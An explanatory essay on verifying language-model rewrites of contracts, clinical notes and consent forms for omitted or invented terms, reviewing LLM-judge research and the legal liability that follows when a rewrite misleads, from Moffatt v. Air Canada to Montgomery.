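Deleting the bad instruction didn't help, and the judge was still close to guessing even when told directly to look for omissions. The researchers' explanation is that the judge can object to added text, but an omission leaves no text to object to. Asking about a specific item, such as "Does the note record the allergy to clindamycin?", gives the judge a question with a definite answer, unlike the open question "Is anything missing?"

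The first of the two better methods first lists the facts in the conversation without using the note. A second step removes weak entries and grades the rest for severity, and the judge then decides whether the note contains each fact. The other method does all this in a single prompt and needs a model that can reason at length before answering. It costs about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the separate steps, but it returns only a score, without identifying the missing facts as the separate steps do.

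On a smaller set of notes, a judge that gave one overall score improved from 0.570 to 0.634 when the researchers added the list to its prompt. A similar list with a separate verdict for each fact reached 0.786. Roughly 30% of the improvement therefore came with the list, and the rest came from requiring a verdict on each fact.

How the researchers combined the verdicts mattered just as much. Intact notes covered 95.3% of the listed facts on average and notes with an omission covered 92.9%, since one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average. Flagging notes with a low average caught 7.6% of those with omissions, at a cut-off that also flagged 2.1% of intact notes. With the same verdicts and the same rate of false alarms, flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6%. This is the same effect as in the thyroid example, measured here on real data.

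None of these methods is reliable enough for approving a document. The best one missed 63% of all omissions and 41% of the critical ones. The list-based rule caught none of the 57 cases in which a fact was missing from its proper place but appeared under another heading, so an inventory should record where each item belongs as well as whether it appears. The list-based method was also worse than the simple judges at detecting additions, because an invented sentence doesn't reduce the share of facts covered. Detecting additions requires the second pass, from the note back to the source.

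On 261 notes from commercial scribes, false alarms rose to 22% for the list and 44% for the single prompt. Real notes leave out many details that nobody needs. A rewrite of a contract is supposed to keep everything with legal force, so fewer of its omissions should be harmless. Anyone who uses these methods will still have to set new cut-offs using their own documents.

### An incomplete list can mislead the judge

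An LLM judge that is given a list may stop reading the texts. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked four judges whether an answer cited an internet technical standard that a newer one had replaced. The judges saw descriptions of both standards and, in some runs, a record of replacements with half its entries removed.

| Judge | Caught from the texts alone | Caught with the incomplete record |
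|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

When the record lacked the relevant entry and described the old standard as still in force, the judges usually passed the answer without comment. After a warning that the record was incomplete, the three larger models caught most of the errors they had missed this way, but they also raised some false alarms.

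A contract inventory that omits an exception doesn't deny that the exception exists, so the effect may be weaker. But if the model that builds the inventory overlooks the hospital exception, nothing in the list will prompt a judge to check for it. It would be prudent to tell the judge that the list may have gaps and to run one check without it. More important, a person should compare the inventory with the source text before anyone relies on it.

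### Faults in contracts

Two larger tests use real contracts. *Better Call CLAUSE* used a model to plant faults in contracts from two public collections, producing more than 7,500 altered versions. The faults were ambiguities, omissions, misused terms, structural flaws and inconsistencies, and each either contradicted another part of the contract or conflicted with the law. In the first task, the model being tested received the original and the altered contract and had to determine whether there were any discrepancies. This resembles checking a rewrite, although the paper tests fault-finding, not rewriting.

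Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the four models, did well only on recall. It flagged 95.8% of the commercial contracts altered by an omission that created an internal contradiction. Its precision was 49.6%, so about half of its flags were wrong. Together with its accuracy of 49.8%, these figures imply that it also flagged about 95% of the contracts without a fault. GPT-4o mini's accuracy on the same contracts was 33.7%, worse than a coin toss.

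All four models are small or old by current standards, and newer ones would surely do better. The question was also very unhelpful because it called for a single yes or no about an entire contract. When the models had to point to the faults and explain them, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the explanations around 4 out of 5 for clarity but between 1.4 and 2.6 for completeness. A fluent explanation of a supposed fault is therefore weak evidence that the checker has understood it.

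*LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) tested four models on extracting 41 types of clause from 510 commercial contracts. A fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared each answer with experts' annotations on five points: the core facts, numbers, dates, modality and negation, and exceptions. An answer counted as wrong if it failed to match on any of them.

By this standard, something was wrong with 51% to 57% of the clauses that the models found. The rate was 65% to 74% for obligations and entitlements, and about the same for amounts, but only 29% to 35% for dates and periods. A rewrite has to copy only one value for a date, but for an obligation it has to preserve a verb, a scope and often an exception. A checker with limited time should focus on obligations and amounts.

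The overall error rate is probably overstated. If a model quoted an exception that the experts had left out of their annotation, the judge was supposed to mark the answer wrong, even if the exception was in the contract. No human checked the judge's labels. The differences between models are more useful than the totals, because the same judge marked every model's answers.

Yadav and Gurugubelli also measured the direction of the errors. Among a model's wrong answers, let $p_{\text{extra}}$ be the percentage with an invented condition and $p_{\text{missing}}$ the percentage with a lost one. Their index is

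$$\frac{p_{\text{extra}} - p_{\text{missing}}}{100}$$

so a positive number means that the model mostly invents and a negative one that it mostly omits. In the table, the smaller percentage in each row is calculated from the index.

| Model | Clauses with wrong content | Lost a condition | Invented a condition | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 51.8% | 4.9% | 21.0% | +0.161 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 23.7% | 3.5% | −0.202 |

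The totals are almost equal, but the models need different checks. If GPT-5.2 behaved the same way when rewriting, a reviewer would do best to trace each statement in the rewrite back to the contract. With Qwen3-32B, the reviewer would start from the contract and look for what the rewrite had left out. For both models, most of the remaining errors concerned scope, which the index does not count.

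Having models argue with each other fixed only part of the problem. Yadav and Gurugubelli gave a smaller model's answers to model agents that challenged, defended and verified them. On 120 contracts, reports of clauses that didn't exist fell from 524 to 287, but misreports of clauses that did exist went from 642 to 641. The debate helped establish that a contract had no liability cap, for example, but didn't help catch errors in reporting a cap that existed. This may be because all the agents ran on the same underlying model.

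### Translating clauses into formal rules

Another possible check translates both texts into logical rules and compares the rules. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, used a logic with markers for what is obligatory [O], permitted [P] and forbidden [F], in which one rule can override another. The invented insurance clause, apart from its cap, might become:

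$$r_1:\ \text{loss}(x) \Rightarrow [O]\ \text{writtenNotice}(x)$$

$$r_2:\ \text{loss}(x),\ \text{lateNotice}(x) \Rightarrow [P]\ \text{refusePayment}(x)$$

$$r_3:\ \text{loss}(x),\ \text{lateNotice}(x),\ \text{inHospital}(x) \Rightarrow [F]\ \text{refusePayment}(x)$$

Rule $r_3$ overrides $r_2$. If a rewrite changes "must" to "may", the marker in $r_1$ changes from [O] to [P]. If it drops the hospital exception, $r_3$ disappears. A program could report either change without any judgment about how similar the sentences are.

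Horner and colleagues tested the translation on part of an Australian telecommunications code about handling complaints, for which experts had written 52 rules. In the final experiments the models labelled every obligation, permission and prohibition correctly, which is encouraging because similarity scores handle "must" and "may" so badly. The models did less well on whole rules. The best set-ups reproduced 36 of the experts' 52 (69%), and the best precision was 81%.

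The code lets a company close a complaint only if the customer agrees or the company has followed certain other clauses. A model wrote four correct rules about when the company may close a complaint, but left out the general rule that it otherwise must not. Without that rule, nothing stopped the company from closing a complaint whenever it liked. The same omission would matter a great deal in a rewrite.

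An imperfect translator also raises false alarms, because it has to translate two texts. Suppose it captures each rule 69% of the time, with independent errors in the source text and the rewrite. Even if the rewrite is perfect, the chance that a given rule turns up in only one of the translations is

$$2 \times 0.69 \times 0.31 \approx 0.43$$

The errors would probably overlap partly, which would lower that figure, and some of the missing 31% were correct rules that the experts had phrased differently. Even so, a lawyer would face a long list of differences that don't reflect any change in meaning.

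Better models will improve the translation, but they can't settle disagreement about which translation is right. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders translated the same parts of Australia's Copyright Act into rules. Even after they had agreed on a vocabulary, only 26% to 53% of their rules matched in meaning. The models also lost cross-references, for instance by naming a clause in one rule and never connecting it to the rules for that clause. For now, the labels for duties and permissions look useful as one extra check on modality, but a match between two sets of rules doesn't prove that a rewrite is faithful.

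### A checking procedure

The evidence supports the following order of work, although no one has tested the whole procedure on rewrites.

1. Build the inventory from the source text alone, before anyone looks at the rewrite. Include the definitions and any clause that the text refers to.
2. Have a lawyer or clinician compare the inventory with the source text, add what is missing and mark the critical items, using written criteria.
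3. Ask a model about one item at a time. It should answer "kept", "changed" or "absent" and quote the words in the rewrite that support the answer.
4. Check every statement in the rewrite against the source text in the same way, including the examples and explanations.
5. Compare amounts, dates, negatives and words such as "must" and "may" directly, with a simple program where possible.
6. Send the rewrite back if any critical item is changed or absent, whatever the percentage for the rest.

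Asking about one item at a time also avoids the problem with LexFlip's model judge, whose rubric took off only one point per error.

A clean result doesn't prove that a rewrite is safe, since the best judge of clinical notes missed about four in ten critical omissions. Even if the law doesn't require it, a lawyer should read both texts in full before anyone signs or enacts a replacement text, and a clinician should do the same before a hospital gives patients a rewritten consent form. For a low-stakes companion text, it may be enough for a person to read the critical items and whatever the model flagged. A lawyer also has to decide how to handle ambiguous wording in the source, such as the "shall" in Rule 56, because the inventory can't list a meaning that courts haven't settled.

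Human readers overlook omissions too. The clinical-notes study cites an experiment in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether omissions or false statements. The lawyer or clinician should therefore check each critical item in the inventory against the rewrite.

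## Who answers when a rewritten contract or rule misleads

Even a careful check misses some errors. Who bears the resulting loss depends mainly on which text binds the parties, who supplied the rewrite, and whether the reader had good reason to trust it. No reported decision appears to deal with a language model's rewrite of a contract or statute that departed from its source, so lawyers have to reason from cases about other misleading explanations. The answers differ from country to country.

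The best-known AI cases that courts decided in 2025 and 2026 concern invented legal citations, a different error from a fluent summary that omits an exclusion. In *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitrator's award in April 2026 because an AI tool had made up every legal citation in it. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes this as the first publicly reported annulment of its kind. The court accepted that arbitrators may use AI for help, as long as they make the decisions themselves.

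### Which text binds

If an insurer issues a replacement contract that omits a cap, it ordinarily can't restore the cap by producing the old wording, because the replacement is now the contract. Courts can correct a signed document that fails to record what both sides had agreed, a remedy called rectification in England and reformation in the United States. But a customer who saw only the new version never agreed to a cap. The insurer would have a better case if it and the customer had agreed on the cap by email beforehand, or if the customer had noticed the mistake and said nothing.

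Rewritten legislation works the same way, because the new words become law once a legislature enacts them. An official statement that the changes are only stylistic may persuade a court to give the new words the same meaning as the old ones. The committee behind Rule 56 had made such a statement but did not trust it enough to leave "should" in place of "shall".

A companion text normally leaves the contract as it was, but a policy can declare its summary part of the contract. If a customer sees only the summary before she clicks "I accept" and receives the full terms later, a court may have to decide whether the omitted terms became part of the contract. Many companies try to settle the matter with a clause under which the full text prevails if the two differ. They could instead promise that whichever version is better for the customer prevails, which would give them a strong reason to check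 the rewrite.

### The insurer's own summary

A home insurance policy might cover water escaping from pipes but exclude damage that occurs after the home has been empty for more than 30 days. If a model's summary mentions the cover but omits the exclusion, a policyholder who reads the summary could spend six weeks at her daughter's and come back to a burst pipe and $9,000 of damage from the final week that the policy doesn't cover.

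If the insurer's own tool wrote the summary, she could claim for negligent misrepresentation, liability for a careless false statement that someone reasonably relied on. The nearest case about software is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt read in an answer from Air Canada's chatbot that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but did not receive the reduced fare.

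A claimant has to prove five things: the company owed a duty of care, its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading, the company was negligent, the claimant reasonably relied on the statement, and the reliance caused a loss. The tribunal found all five. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and he saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another.

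The policyholder's position is similar to Moffatt's. She could have found the correct rule in the policy, as he could have on the linked page, and the insurer had presented the summary as an explanation of that policy. But no sentence in the summary is false, so she would have to argue that saying the policy covers burst pipes is misleading without the exclusion. That argument is much stronger if the summary is headed "What your policy covers" than if it is headed "Some highlights".

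*Moffatt* is a weak precedent. In an e-mail to fellow law academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, presents it as a small step from earlier decisions about pre-programmed tools. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before ChatGPT's release. Neither fact matters much to the reasoning, which depends on whose website it was and would apply equally to a language model.

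An older English case, *Curtis v Chemical Cleaning and Dyeing Co* (1951), comes closer to a misdescribed exclusion. A customer took a wedding dress to be cleaned and asked why she had to sign a receipt. The shop assistant said it excluded liability for certain risks, such as damage to beads and sequins, but it excluded liability for all damage. The dress came back stained, and the Court of Appeal did not let the company rely on the exclusion, even though the assistant had misled her innocently. The assistant's explanation was in effect a companion text that narrowed the clause she had signed.

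On that reasoning, the insurer would be unable to rely on the exclusion and would owe the full $9,000. Many American courts would resist this, because they don't allow a misleading statement to extend coverage to a risk the policy excludes.

### How much the policyholder could recover

Damages for misrepresentation usually put the claimant in the position she would have been in without the false statement, which may be very different from what the summary led her to expect. The amount depends on what she would have done had she known about the exclusion.

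| If she had known about the exclusion | Likely damages |
|---|---|
| She would have paid $60 to extend the cover | $8,940 |
| She would have turned off the water before leaving | $9,000 |
| She would have left anyway and taken the risk | Nothing |

The tribunal in *Moffatt* was more generous than this. Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price, so a strict calculation would have been based on the cost of a different trip, or of no trip. The tribunal instead compared the C$1,630.36 Moffatt had paid with C$979.48, the price with the bereavement fare, and awarded the difference of C$650.88. This in effect gave Moffatt the discount the chatbot had described. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

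The policyholder must also show that she acted on the summary. Dechert's *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* discusses an English case in which the Danish tax authority, SKAT, had paid refunds through an automated system. The system paid whenever someone submitted a completed form, so the court found that the applicants had exploited it without deceiving anyone. That was a fraud claim, and Dechert notes that reliance is still possible when systems are automated. Reliance will matter more as people let AI agents read and accept terms for them. If an agent accepts the policy without using the insurer's summary, the error in the summary has caused no loss.

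### What a disclaimer changes

The insurer will probably add a notice that the summary is not part of the policy and that customers should read the full text. This confirms which document is binding, but it is less useful against a misrepresentation claim because it doesn't make the summary more accurate. It mainly affects whether it was reasonable to rely on the summary alone. A warning beside the sentence about pipes that exclusions apply to empty homes would have led her to the right clause, while a general warning behind a link probably would not have.

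*Moffatt* leaves open how far a contract can exclude this kind of liability. Air Canada relied on terms in its tariff but never produced them, so the tribunal rejected the defence for lack of proof. In an e-mail discussion reproduced in Daly's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), one academic wondered whether the tariff had an entire-agreement clause, which confines a contract to its written terms, and whether such a clause would be enforceable against a consumer in Canada.

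EU countries limit what a business can exclude, under rules that implement *Council Directive 93/13/EEC on unfair terms in consumer contracts* (EUR-Lex, 1993). A standard term does not bind the consumer if it is unfair, meaning that, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in rights and duties to the consumer's detriment. The directive lists terms that may be unfair, including those that inappropriately limit the consumer's rights when the business fails to perform, bind consumers to conditions they had no real opportunity to learn about, or limit the business's duty to honour commitments made by its agents.

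A clause that released an insurer from everything in its own summary resembles the last of these. The comparison isn't exact, because an agent is normally a person or a firm, but an insurer that replaces its staff with software has no obvious claim to more protection than before. Because the list is only indicative, a court would have to assess the clause in its circumstances, including a misleading summary shown just before the purchase.

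The directive also requires written consumer terms to be in "plain, intelligible language", and if the meaning of a term is in doubt, the reading most favourable to the consumer prevails. This rule helps consumers more when a summary rewords a term than when it omits one. Suppose the policy excludes damage while the home is "unoccupied", and the insurer's summary explains this as "nobody has been there for 30 days". A policyholder whose neighbour came in every week to water the plants can argue that "unoccupied" is open to that reading. If the summary omits the exclusion, the policyholder has no alternative reading to rely on, because the omission doesn't make a clear exclusion doubtful.

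Plain language also benefits businesses, because courts can't review the fairness of a contract's price or main subject matter if those terms are plain and intelligible. An accurate rewrite that replaces the original could therefore protect terms that a customer might have challenged in legalese.

### Pension summaries and investment documents

If summaries mislead people, a legislature or court could simply make them binding. The US Supreme Court considered this for employee benefits in the Supreme Court of the United States' *CIGNA Corp. v. Amara* (2011). American law requires the administrator of a pension plan to give employees a summary of it. In 1998 the insurer CIGNA replaced its own staff pension with a new kind of plan and described the change as an overall improvement. It also told employees that the company would not save money, although the new plan saved it $10 million a year.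 (CIGNA later said that it had spent the savings on other benefits.)

The descriptions left out several ways employees could lose. Janice Amara, who brought the case with others on behalf of about 25,000 people, had earned a pension of $1,833 a month from age 55. CIGNA ignored her right to retire early when it set the opening deposit in her new account, and that deposit would have bought her only $900 a month at 55.

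The Court held that a summary is information about the plan and not part of its terms. The law gives the plan's sponsor the power to set the terms and its administrator the job of explaining them. If summaries were binding, the administrator could change the plan by describing it wrongly. Binding summaries would also discourage clear and simple communication, presumably because administrators bound by every word would return to legal language. This last point applies to any companion text. For example, an insurer bound by its summary would have good reason to put every exception back into it.

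The employees could still get a remedy. The Court described three possibilities, all from the body of law called equity:

- Reformation changes the plan itself to correct false or misleading information.
- Estoppel holds the company to what it said, but only for people who relied on it to their detriment.
- Surcharge makes a trustee, or someone in a similar position, pay for the harm that a breach of duty caused. Employees must prove actual harm, but they need not have relied on the summary themselves.

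Surcharge would help an employee who heard about the summary from colleagues but never opened it. In the ruling, which SCOTUSblog covers, Justices Scalia and Thomas agreed with the result but considered the discussion of remedies unnecessary to it. The trial judge later reformed the plan again, and an appeals court upheld that decision in 2014.

*Amara* would apply fairly directly to an employer that had a model write the summary of its benefit plan, because the court's reasoning does not depend on whether a human wrote the summary. It is less useful to the policyholder with the burst pipe, because an insurer selling a home policy usually does not owe its customers the trustee-like duties that a plan administrator owes employees.

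The EU took a middle course for investments. Regulation 1286/2014, in the consolidated version on EUR-Lex (2024), requires a short key information document for packaged investments sold to the public, including life insurance with an investment element. Under article 11, the product's manufacturer is liable on the basis of this document alone only if it is misleading, inaccurate, inconsistent with the relevant binding documents, or in breach of the rules on its content. An investor who shows a loss from relying on a document with any of these faults may claim damages under national law, and the manufacturer can't contract out of this liability.

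Under article 11, therefore, a difference between the summary and the contract is itself a ground for liability, but the summary does not become the contract. The article also covers translations of the key information document, the closest thing to a rewrite in the regulation. If a bank's chatbot simplified the document further, the result would not be the key information document, and article 11 would not obviously apply. The bank might instead breach article 9, which forbids marketing communications that contradict the document or diminish its significance.

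The regulation doesn't cover an ordinary home insurance policy. But article 11 would be a workable model for companion texts generally, since it lets a company write simply and holds it liable when the simple version is wrong.

### A signing platform's summary

Suppose the insurer sends the policy through Docusign, and Docusign's tool writes the summary that lacks the exclusion. In a press release of 13 January 2026, Docusign (2026) announced summaries and a question-and-answer tool for signers in the US, the UK and Australia. In its blog post introducing the feature, Docusign describes broader availability, covering all English-language documents worldwide.

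The company's AI terms, in the version that Docusign (2025) dated 12 August 2025, are much more cautious than the announcement.

| What the announcement offers signers | What the AI terms provide |
|---|---|
| A chance to "truly understand what you're signing" | No warranty for AI output, which may be incorrect |
| "Direct answers without digging through pages of legal text" | The customer must review the output for accuracy, including through human review |
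| Signing "faster, with confidence" | The output is not legal advice, and the customer decides whether it is suitable |

The "customer" in these terms is the business that subscribes, here the insurer. The insurer owns the summary and has the job of checking it, but may never see it. Forum user bdwilliams (2025) complained about an earlier version of the feature in *How To Disable AI Summary?*, and a Docusign moderator explained that signers generate a summary by clicking a button. If the current version works the same way, the summary doesn't exist until the policyholder asks for it, and only the policyholder, who needs the policy explained, can check it.

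She could try to claim against Docusign, again most likely for negligent misrepresentation. She would have to establish a duty of care, which is harder than against the insurer because courts are often reluctant to make a company pay for the purely financial losses of someone who is not its client. She could argue that Docusign addressed its promises to signers like her, and that a summary that spares people from "digging through" the contract invites them to rely on it. Docusign could point to its caution that the summaries don't replace legal advice, which Tech Newsday's *DocuSign launches AI tool to help users understand what they’re signing* reports.

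It is unclear whether Docusign's general terms would bind her. The January 2025 version covers everyone who uses Docusign's services but excludes personal, consumer use (Docusign, 2025). If the terms do apply, they limit Docusign's total liability to the fees she paid over the past year or $100, whichever is greater. A signer pays nothing, so she could recover at most $100 of her $9,000, though Docusign concedes that some exclusions may not apply to consumers. If the terms don't apply, she has no contract with Docusign to sue on, but she also hasn't accepted the limit.

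The insurer could be liable too. It chose to send the policy through a service that offers summaries, and according to the forum moderator, senders can turn them off if their subscription allows it. The insurer also benefits from the feature, which Docusign (2026) promotes to senders under the heading "Drive Conversion" in its January 2026 release notes. A court might see the summary as part of the insurer's sales process, as the tribunal in *Moffatt* saw the chatbot as part of the airline's website. The insurer could reasonably reply that it neither wrote nor saw the summary, and that the policyholder knew it came from Docusign. That defence would be poor if customers had already complained about the summaries.

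Even if she sued only Docusign, the insurer could end up paying. Under the general terms, a customer has to cover claims that third parties bring against Docusign because of the customer's use of the service. Large companies often negotiate their own agreements, so an insurer should check its agreement before it turns the summaries on.

### The customer's own chatbot

If the policyholder pastes the policy into a chatbot of her own choosing and its rewrite omits the exclusion, she will probably bear the loss herself. The insurer made no statement beyond the policy itself. The chatbot's maker has usually disclaimed accuracy in its terms, and she would struggle to show that it accepted responsibility for explaining her policy. She would have a better argument against the maker of a tool sold specifically for explaining contracts. In the EU she could also ask a court to treat the disclaimer as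 an unfair term. Product liability law mainly concerns injury and damage to property, so it is unlikely to help with a refused insurance claim.

A case described by DAC Beachcroft shows how little sympathy a user can expect. A court struck out the claim of someone who had relied on an automated legal tool to prepare it. The court did not criticise the technology or decide whether the toolmaker owed the user compensation.

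A policyholder misled by a chatbot's rewrite keeps any rights that don't depend on it. If an exclusion in her policy is ambiguous, EU law interprets it in her favour, whatever the chatbot told her. The insurer might also be responsible if it deliberately worded the policy to mislead such software, a tactic Arbel and Becher warned about in 2022.

A policyholder can protect herself most easily by checking the chatbot's reading with the insurer in writing. She might ask, "Am I covered if a pipe bursts while I am away for six weeks?" If an employee wrongly says yes, the insurer has made the false statement itself, and she has a record of it.

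### A lawyer's tool

A client who pays a lawyer to explain the policy has the clearest claim. The lawyer owes her reasonable care under their contract and usually in negligence too, and using a model doesn't change that duty. If a competent lawyer would have told her about the exclusion, her lawyer is liable for leaving it out, whether a model, a trainee or a partner first omitted it. She must still prove what she would have done differently, so the amounts in the table above also apply. But the lawyer is likely to have insurance against such claims.

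Recent court decisions about lawyers and AI mostly concern documents for judges rather than advice to clients. Taylor Wessing (2026) reviews two English cases in which courts gave guidance and reports that the individual who submits material to a court is responsible for its accuracy. Lawyers who failed to check have faced public criticism, orders to pay wasted costs and referral to their regulators.

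A warning from the software can make the lawyer's position worse, because the lawyer can't then claim that the risk was a surprise. The Law Gazette reports on a judgment involving the firm Pinsent Masons, in which a junior associate had used AI to prepare an application without the lawyers in charge knowing. The judge had the chat transcript, which contained repeated reminders to check citations against authoritative sources. Such reminders also protect the company that makes the tool.

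David Howorth of Avvoka, a legal software company, told the Gazette that invented citations are the most obvious kind of AI error, because a cited rule either exists or doesn't. A missing exclusion is harder to find, so a lawyer who checks only what the summary contains has not done enough.

Lawyers have less freedom than software companies to disclaim responsibility. In most US states, professional rules bar them from limiting malpractice liability in advance unless a separate lawyer represents the client in making that agreement. The duties of a firm that offers a free tool to the public, like the summariser from Manak Solicitors, are less certain. Someone who uploads a tenancy agreement may not be a client, so the firm may owe her no more than any other website operator would. But she has more reason to trust a summary from a solicitor than one from a general chatbot, and a court could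 take that into account.

### Official explanations of rules

People who rely on a government's plain-language version of a law often have less protection than customers who rely on a private company's plain-language version of a contract, because officials can't change a statute by misdescribing it.

EUR-Lex publishes a consolidated version of the Unfair Contract Terms Directive that merges the original text with later amendments. It has a notice that the text has no legal effect and that the EU institutions accept no liability for its contents. Only the versions in the Official Journal are authentic. A reworded explanation is unlikely to have legal authority when even an official copy in the legislature's own words has none.

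In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), two Idaho farmers told the local committee of a government insurer that they were replanting spring wheat on land where winter wheat had been growing. The committee assured them that the whole crop was insurable, but a published regulation excluded replanted wheat. After a drought destroyed most of the crop, the US Supreme Court held that the regulation bound the farmers even though they did not know about it. The government insurer therefore did not have to pay, though a private insurer might well have had to.

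The Court went further in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). A retired Navy welder asked how much he could earn without losing his disability pension, and staff gave him outdated information, including an old form. He took on extra work and lost six months of benefits. The Court refused to restore them, because the government can pay out money only as a statute allows. A claim based on an agency's model-written guide would be no stronger than his.

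Reliance works better as a defence against punishment. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), the Court reversed the convictions of witnesses who had refused to answer questions after a state commission wrongly told them they could refuse. Similarly, if a shop owner reads the Labor Department's shorthand of "20 weeks" and concludes that weeks with only one day's work don't count, she would still owe the unemployment tax but might escape a penalty for paying it late.

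Under the doctrine of legitimate expectation, English courts will sometimes hold a public body to a clear and unqualified statement about how it will treat people. But they are reluctant to enforce a promise that the body had no legal power to make. Someone who relies on a guide that gives too late a deadline may therefore be protected if the agency has discretion to accept late applications, but may not be if a statute fixes the date.

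Agencies can reduce this risk without changing the law. Where they control enforcement, they can promise not to penalise anyone who follows the plain-language version. That promise would also give them a reason to check it closely. They usually can't promise to pay benefits according to the plain-language version, so a guide to who qualifies for a payment needs the most careful comparison with the statute.

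## Who answers when a rewritten consent form leaves out a risk

A doctor who doesn't mention a risk may have to pay for the injury if it happens, and that can cost far more than a refused insurance claim. Courts don't seem to have ruled yet on a consent form rewritten by a language model, but existing informed consent law covers most of what they would have to decide.

### What the patient has to prove

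The invented form in the first section warned of permanent facial weakness in about 2% of patients. Suppose a model rewrites the warning as "Some people notice weakness in the face afterwards." A singer signs the rewrite, has the operation and can no longer move one side of her mouth. To win a negligence claim, she normally has to prove that:

- her doctor did not tell her about a material risk
- she would have decided differently if she had known about it
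- that risk then happened and injured her

Legal systems differ on who decides what is material. The professional standard requires doctors to disclose what responsible doctors would disclose, while the patient-based standard requires them to disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know. The leading American case for the patient-based standard is *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), in which a surgeon had not told a 19-year-old that a back operation carried about a 1% risk of paralysis. A federal appeals court held that the patient's right to decide, rather than medical custom, determines how much a doctor must disclose. Some states followed the ruling, and others kept the professional standard.

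The UK Supreme Court changed Britain's rule on which risks doctors must disclose in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, who was small and had diabetes, faced a 9% to 10% chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth (shoulder dystocia). Her obstetrician did not mention it, because the chance of serious harm to the baby was very small. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was left with severe disabilities.

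According to the UK Supreme Court's summary of the judgment (2015), a risk is material if a reasonable patient in the same situation would probably consider it important, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would. Medical Protection's *New judgment on patient consent* explains that the professional standard, known in Britain as the *Bolam* test, still applies to other kinds of medical negligence.

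The professional standard gives a hospital less protection against a faulty rewrite than it might seem to. A surgeon could defend the singer's form only by showing that responsible surgeons also leave out the permanence of the weakness. The hospital's old form included it, which would be good evidence that responsible surgeons do mention it.

Courts also differ on how to judge what the patient would have decided if told of the risk. The judges in *Canterbury* asked what a prudent person in the patient's position would have done, because an injured patient will sincerely believe in hindsight that she would have refused. British courts ask what the actual patient would have done, which helps patients with unusual reasons to refuse, such as a singer who needs to protect her face. In *Montgomery*, the obstetrician's own evidence helped settle this question, because she had said that diabetic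 women who heard about shoulder dystocia would ask for a caesarean.

In England, a patient can also win if a warning would only have led them to postpone the operation. The House of Lords decided this in *Chester v Afshar* (2004), where a surgeon had failed to warn of a small risk of nerve damage.

The requirement of an injury keeps most faulty forms out of court. Suppose 1,000 patients sign the singer's form, and one in ten would have refused the operation if they had known the true risk. If the risk is the same for everyone, the expected number with a claim is

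$$1000 \times 0.10 \times 0.02 = 2$$

The other 98 people who would have refused the operation also agreed to it, but they have no facial weakness to sue over. A hospital could therefore use the form for years without receiving a complaint.

### The form and the conversation

A signed form is evidence of what the doctor disclosed, but the conversation counts too. If the surgeon told the singer that about 1 in 50 patients have permanent weakness, the bad rewrite does not make the disclosure inadequate. The surgeon would still have to prove that the conversation took place, even though the signed form describes the risk differently. A note in the medical record from that day would help a great deal.

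An accurate form isn't enough by itself. The judges in *Montgomery* wrote that doctors do not fulfil their duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or by routinely collecting signatures. This is a legal argument for plain language, since a patient who can't follow the original form learns little from it.

The consent discussion may be too short to make up for a form that leaves out a risk. *Is Consent-GPT valid?* (Allen, Hannikainen and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 550 UK surgeons in which 49% said they finished consent discussions in ten minutes or less. Junior doctors, who often have these discussions for the surgeon, may not know the procedure well enough to notice the omission.

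The form has more legal weight in some places, such as Texas, where a panel of doctors and lawyers lists the risks to disclose for particular procedures. If a doctor discloses those risks in the prescribed way, courts presume the disclosure was adequate. If the doctor leaves one out, courts presume the omission was negligent. Either side can try to rebut a presumption against it with other evidence. A Texas hospital that simplified the panel's wording could therefore lose the presumption of adequate disclosure, even if it changed only a few words.

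### When the complication is still on the list

The hardest cases are those where the rewrite names a complication but leaves out its likelihood or severity. The table covers cases where the surgeon added nothing in conversation and the court applies the patient-based standard.

| Wording in the rewrite | Probable view of the disclosure |
|---|---|
| "About 2 in every 100 people are left with weakness in the face that never goes away" | Adequate |
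| "Some people notice weakness in the face afterwards" | Inadequate, because most patients would care whether the weakness is permanent |
| "Very rarely, people are left with weakness in the face that never goes away" | Arguable, because the patient knows the worst outcome but may think it far less likely than it is |

The UK Supreme Court held that the significance of a risk "cannot be reduced to percentages". A consent form can therefore be adequate without the 2% figure, but a low percentage does not justify leaving the risk out.

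*Montgomery* also shows how a shorter text can be accurate but inadequate. The Scottish courts had concentrated on the small risk of grave harm to the baby, while the Supreme Court looked at the much larger risk of shoulder dystocia, an emergency that is also dangerous for the mother. A rewrite that kept only "serious harm to your baby is very unlikely" would be true but would omit the risk that decided the case.

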